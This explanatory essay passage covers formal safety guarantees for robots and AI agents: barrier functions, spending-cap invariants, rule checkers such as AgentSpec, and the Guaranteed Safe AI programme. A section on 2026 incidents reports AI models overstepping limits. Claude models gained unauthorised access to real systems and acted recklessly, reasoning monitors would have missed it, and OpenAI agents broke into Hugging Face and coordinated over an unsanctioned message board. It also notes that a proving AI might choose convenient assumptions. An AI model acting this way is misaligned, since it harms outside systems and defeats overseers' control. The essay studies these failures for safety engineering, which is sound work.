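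For some hazards, nobody can write a usable physical model. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that stops a robot from spilling the contents of a bag. Instead of equations, the filter uses a neural network that predicts what the camera will see next, so it is only as reliable as those predictions. Such predictions can be badly wrong, as they were for the walking robots that never fell in their learned simulator.

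### The wrong medicine

Suppose a robot hands a patient one of two identical bottles, and only one contains the right medicine. A barrier function that depends only on positions and speeds has the same value for both, so the filter will keep the robot from hitting the patient but won't stop it from handing over the wrong medicine.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents measurements of this problem, using pairs of tasks that require almost the same movement but differ in whether the result is harmful. In tests on a real arm, a model trained only on harmless tasks succeeded in 89% of attempts at a harmless handover and in 82% of attempts to hand a dangerous object to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin. Over five pairs of tasks, the average success rate was 46.0% for the harmless versions and 39.6% for the harmful ones.

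Adding examples of refusals to the training data reduced the harmful average to 0.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked or sounded alike, such as the handover to a baby. Chen and colleagues also tried a second model as a judge. It flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the cases where the robot threw away something valuable.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) notes that barrier functions assume someone has already described the hazard in terms the controller can use. These functions don't cover mistakes in perceiving the scene or understanding the instruction.

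An engineer can extend the model to cover the medicine. The robot could scan each bottle's barcode, and the filter could keep the gripper closed unless the code matches the prescription. The engineer can then easily prove that the robot never releases an unmatched bottle. The patient's safety still depends on the bottle being labeled correctly and the prescription listing the right drug, neither of which can be checked with a camera on the robot.

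### What plays the part of physics for a software agent

The barcode rule and most limits on software agents contain no equation of motion. But some quantities in an agent's surroundings change in predictable ways, much like the variables in a qualitative differential equation.

| Quantity | How it can change | What has to enforce this |
|---|---|---|
| Total money spent | never falls | one ledger that handles every payment |
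| Permissions | shrink unless a person adds one | an access system the agent can't edit |
| Requests sent | rise at a limited rate | a gateway that every request must pass through |

The laws in this table hold only while the programs in the last column work and the agent cannot bypass them. A proof about an agent therefore needs evidence that these laws hold, whereas a proof about a pendulum can usually take the physics for granted, because gravity acts whatever the controller does.

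Suppose an agent may spend at most $500 in total, and each action costs at most $20. If S is the amount already spent, the ledger allows an action only when

S + cost ≤ 500

The set of states with S at or below 500 is invariant. S starts at zero, an allowed action leaves it at or below 500, and a refused action leaves it unchanged. Refusing plays the same role as full braking because it is always available and always safe. The proof covers any number of actions and any language model, including one that is trying to overspend.

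A rate limit also guarantees a minimum time before the agent can spend a given amount. If the gateway allows three payments a minute, the agent needs at least eight minutes to spend $500, which may be long enough for a person to notice a problem.

The proof assumes that nothing changes between the check and the payment. Suppose ten agents share the budget and have spent $480. All ten read the balance at the same moment, and each finds that it can spend another $20. If they all do, the total is $680. With n agents, each making one payment of up to $20 based on an old balance, the total can reach 500 + 20(n − 1).

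There are several ways to restore the guarantee:

- **Reserve first.** The ledger checks the balance and adds the $20 in a single step that no other request can interrupt, then releases the payment. One agent gets the last $20, and the other nine get a refusal.
- **Divide the budget.** Each agent gets its own $50. No coordination is necessary, but if every action costs $20, each agent has to stop at $40, and $100 of the budget goes unused.
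- **Keep a margin.** Agents may act only on balances of $300 or less. If each has at most one payment under way, the total can't pass $500. If they happen to take turns, they stop at $320.

The margin has the same purpose as the extra distance a car needs when its sensor may be wrong. Reserving first is usually better because it removes the uncertainty, but it requires a single ledger that every agent can access.

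Other failures come from what the model leaves out. A $20 action that starts a monthly subscription costs $240 over a year. If a payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost, a ledger that counts only confirmed payments will understate spending. Refunds can lower the total, so the engineer has to decide whether the limit applies to all payments or to payments minus refunds. An agent that can find a saved card number and type it into a web page can bypass the ledger. Even if the engineer fixes all of this, the agent could spend the full $500 on something useless.

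### Rules for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a general tool for checks of this kind. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In one example, an agent that is about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family has to stop and ask the user first. A rule can also block the action, replace it with another, or make the language model reconsider.

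Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. Two categories accounted for 58 of the unflagged attempts, and in both, the agent's code did not contain the fault the request asked for. Without those categories, the rules caught 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%. Most of the remaining misses were in a single category, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. After inspecting the flagged programs, the researchers judged 58 of them harmless.

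For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For a self-driving system, the rules prevented violations in all eight test scenarios, and checking them took milliseconds.

Many of these rules look for warning signs in a program or plan, such as a command that deletes files or a web address missing from an approved list. A program can often produce the same effect in a form the rule doesn't recognise. The $500 ledger avoids this problem because it acts when money leaves the account, whatever program requested the payment. It is therefore easier to prove that a limit of this kind holds, but many harms, such as leaking a secret in an ordinary email, don't involve a quantity that can be counted and capped.

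Someone also has to write the rules. Wang and colleagues asked o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, to do it. For the household robot, about 96% of what o1's rules flagged was unsafe, but the rules caught only 71% of the unsafe tasks. One rule missed a kettle full of wine on a stove. Another banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Newer models may write better rules, but a rule, like any other model of the world, can leave out a case or cover too much.

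Later work extends the approach to behavior over time. The same group's Pro2Guard, also from 2025, uses recorded runs to estimate how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state, and intervenes before it does. The estimates depend on future runs resembling the recorded ones. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) instead expresses rules for a robot's plans in temporal logic.

### Two false assumptions in 2026

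Incidents in 2026 tested assumptions that many proofs about software agents would need. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

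The false assumption was that the test environment was isolated. Even a mathematically correct proof that the model could affect only simulated machines would have relied on that assumption. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

An engineer could test such an assumption with a separate program that tries to reach an outside address before and during each run, and stops the run if it gets an answer. This program is a runtime monitor for the model of the environment, like one that compares a car's actual braking with the braking assumed in its proof. It can't rule out connections it doesn't test.

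Anthropic also faulted the models themselves, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated repeat of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Relying on the model to behave well once the isolation has failed would therefore be unwise.

Monitors that read the model's written reasoning had a related weakness. They would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A fallback controller that shares a faulty lidar with the main controller fails for the same reason. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's tests.

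The other case involved OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate a program, used an unsanctioned message board.

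Here the false assumption was that the agents could not communicate. Proving a limit for each agent in isolation does not establish a limit for the group. If 1,200 agents each have a $500 cap, together they can spend $600,000. If they can communicate, each can also use what the others have found, which a model of a single agent leaves out. A safer proof would assume that any agents might be communicating and would limit their combined effect.

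### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Several researchers want to apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that powerful AI should run only with a proof that it meets requirements set by people. They proposed that hardware should check for such proofs and block programs without them.

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts: a world model of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification of what is acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification under the model. For the pendulum, these would be the equation of motion, the requirement that the rod never fall, and the reachability tool. The verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

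The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally led. The plan included a phase in which a dedicated team would develop the machine learning that the method needed. ARIA (2025) explains in an interview that it cancelled that phase because it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without its help. It put more effort into the mathematical tools instead.

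Nora Ammann now directs the programme. ARIA says the programme's first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in real use, including projects on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

Critics doubt that the approach can rule out the harms people worry about most. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong guarantees about the physical world would need models far more detailed than anyone can build or measure. People and societies are the hardest to model. To prove that an agent's emails never lead anyone to harm themselves, a verifier would need a model of how every reader might react. Even the direction of an effect may be unclear, since a stronger warning makes some readers more careful and others more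 curious.

An over-approximation that allows every possible reaction to an email would be sound, but some of those reactions would be harmful, so the verdict would always be "unknown". Excluding some reactions makes a proof possible, but someone then has to justify each exclusion. For a water tank, the justification is that water flows out faster when the level is higher, but there is no comparable rule for public opinion.

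One reply is that the model doesn't have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that how much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. Verifying the $500 cap or a limit on how hard a robot can hit someone doesn't require a model of human psychology. ARIA's shift towards software and chips fits this reply, because engineers design those systems and can often describe them exactly.

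Another reply is to accept probabilities instead of certainty. This helps with random events such as gusts of wind, but less with doubts about the model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The proof then guarantees only an overall chance of at most about 1%. A tighter proof would make almost no difference to that limit, so lowering it requires better evidence for the model.

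The critics' argument is convincing for harms that depend on how people interpret and respond to what an AI system does, but much weaker for limits on force, money and access. These limits can restrict the damage an agent does even when nobody can define all the ways it might behave badly. They also restrict useful work, and a company may remove them if its competitors have none.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

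Proofs about real software used to take a great deal of labor. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI systems can now write long proofs in languages such as Lean, where a small program checks every step.

Invariants suit this division of labour because they are hard to find and comparatively easy to check. An AI system can propose thousands of barrier functions for a robot, and a sound checker will reject the ones that don't work. The engineer has to trust the checker but not the AI system. People found the invariants for the car and the blended water-tank controller by hand, and that kind of work should take much less effort with an AI system's help.

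Proofs that take less effort can also help an engineer find out which assumptions matter. With the car, an AI system could repeat the proof for different braking strengths and control periods. With the shared budget, it could drop the assumption that agents act one at a time, discover that the simple check fails, and prove that the agents stay within the limit if they reserve budget before spending it. Engineers often used to prove only one version because repeating the proof took so much effort.

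A proof does not show that its assumptions are true. If the model assumes that agents act one at a time, the computer will accept a proof of the $500 cap, but ten real agents acting at once can still spend $680. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof may also choose an assumption that makes the task easy, such as brakes stronger than the real ones, or define "spent" to exclude pending payments. It could even write contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Someone therefore has to read the definitions and assumptions closely, even if only the computer checks the proof.

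The proof of the seL4 kernel covers how the kernel keeps programs apart, assuming the hardware works correctly. If an engineer connects two programs, the kernel will correctly let data pass between them. A proved kernel would therefore not, by itself, have prevented a test environment from reaching the internet through a connection that someone had left open.
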